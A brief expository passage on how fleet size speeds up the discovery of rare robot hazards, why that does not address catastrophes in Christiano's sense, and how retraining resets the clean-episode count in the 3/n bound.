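A large fleet finds rare hazards sooner. If a hazard occurs in one in a million episodes, one robot running 100 episodes a day would encounter it about once every 27 years, while 1,000 such robots would encounter it about once every ten days and could all receive the fix. This helps with falls and trampled flowers, but not with a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, which must not happen even once. Retraining also resets n, the number of clean episodes in the 3/n bound, to zero.
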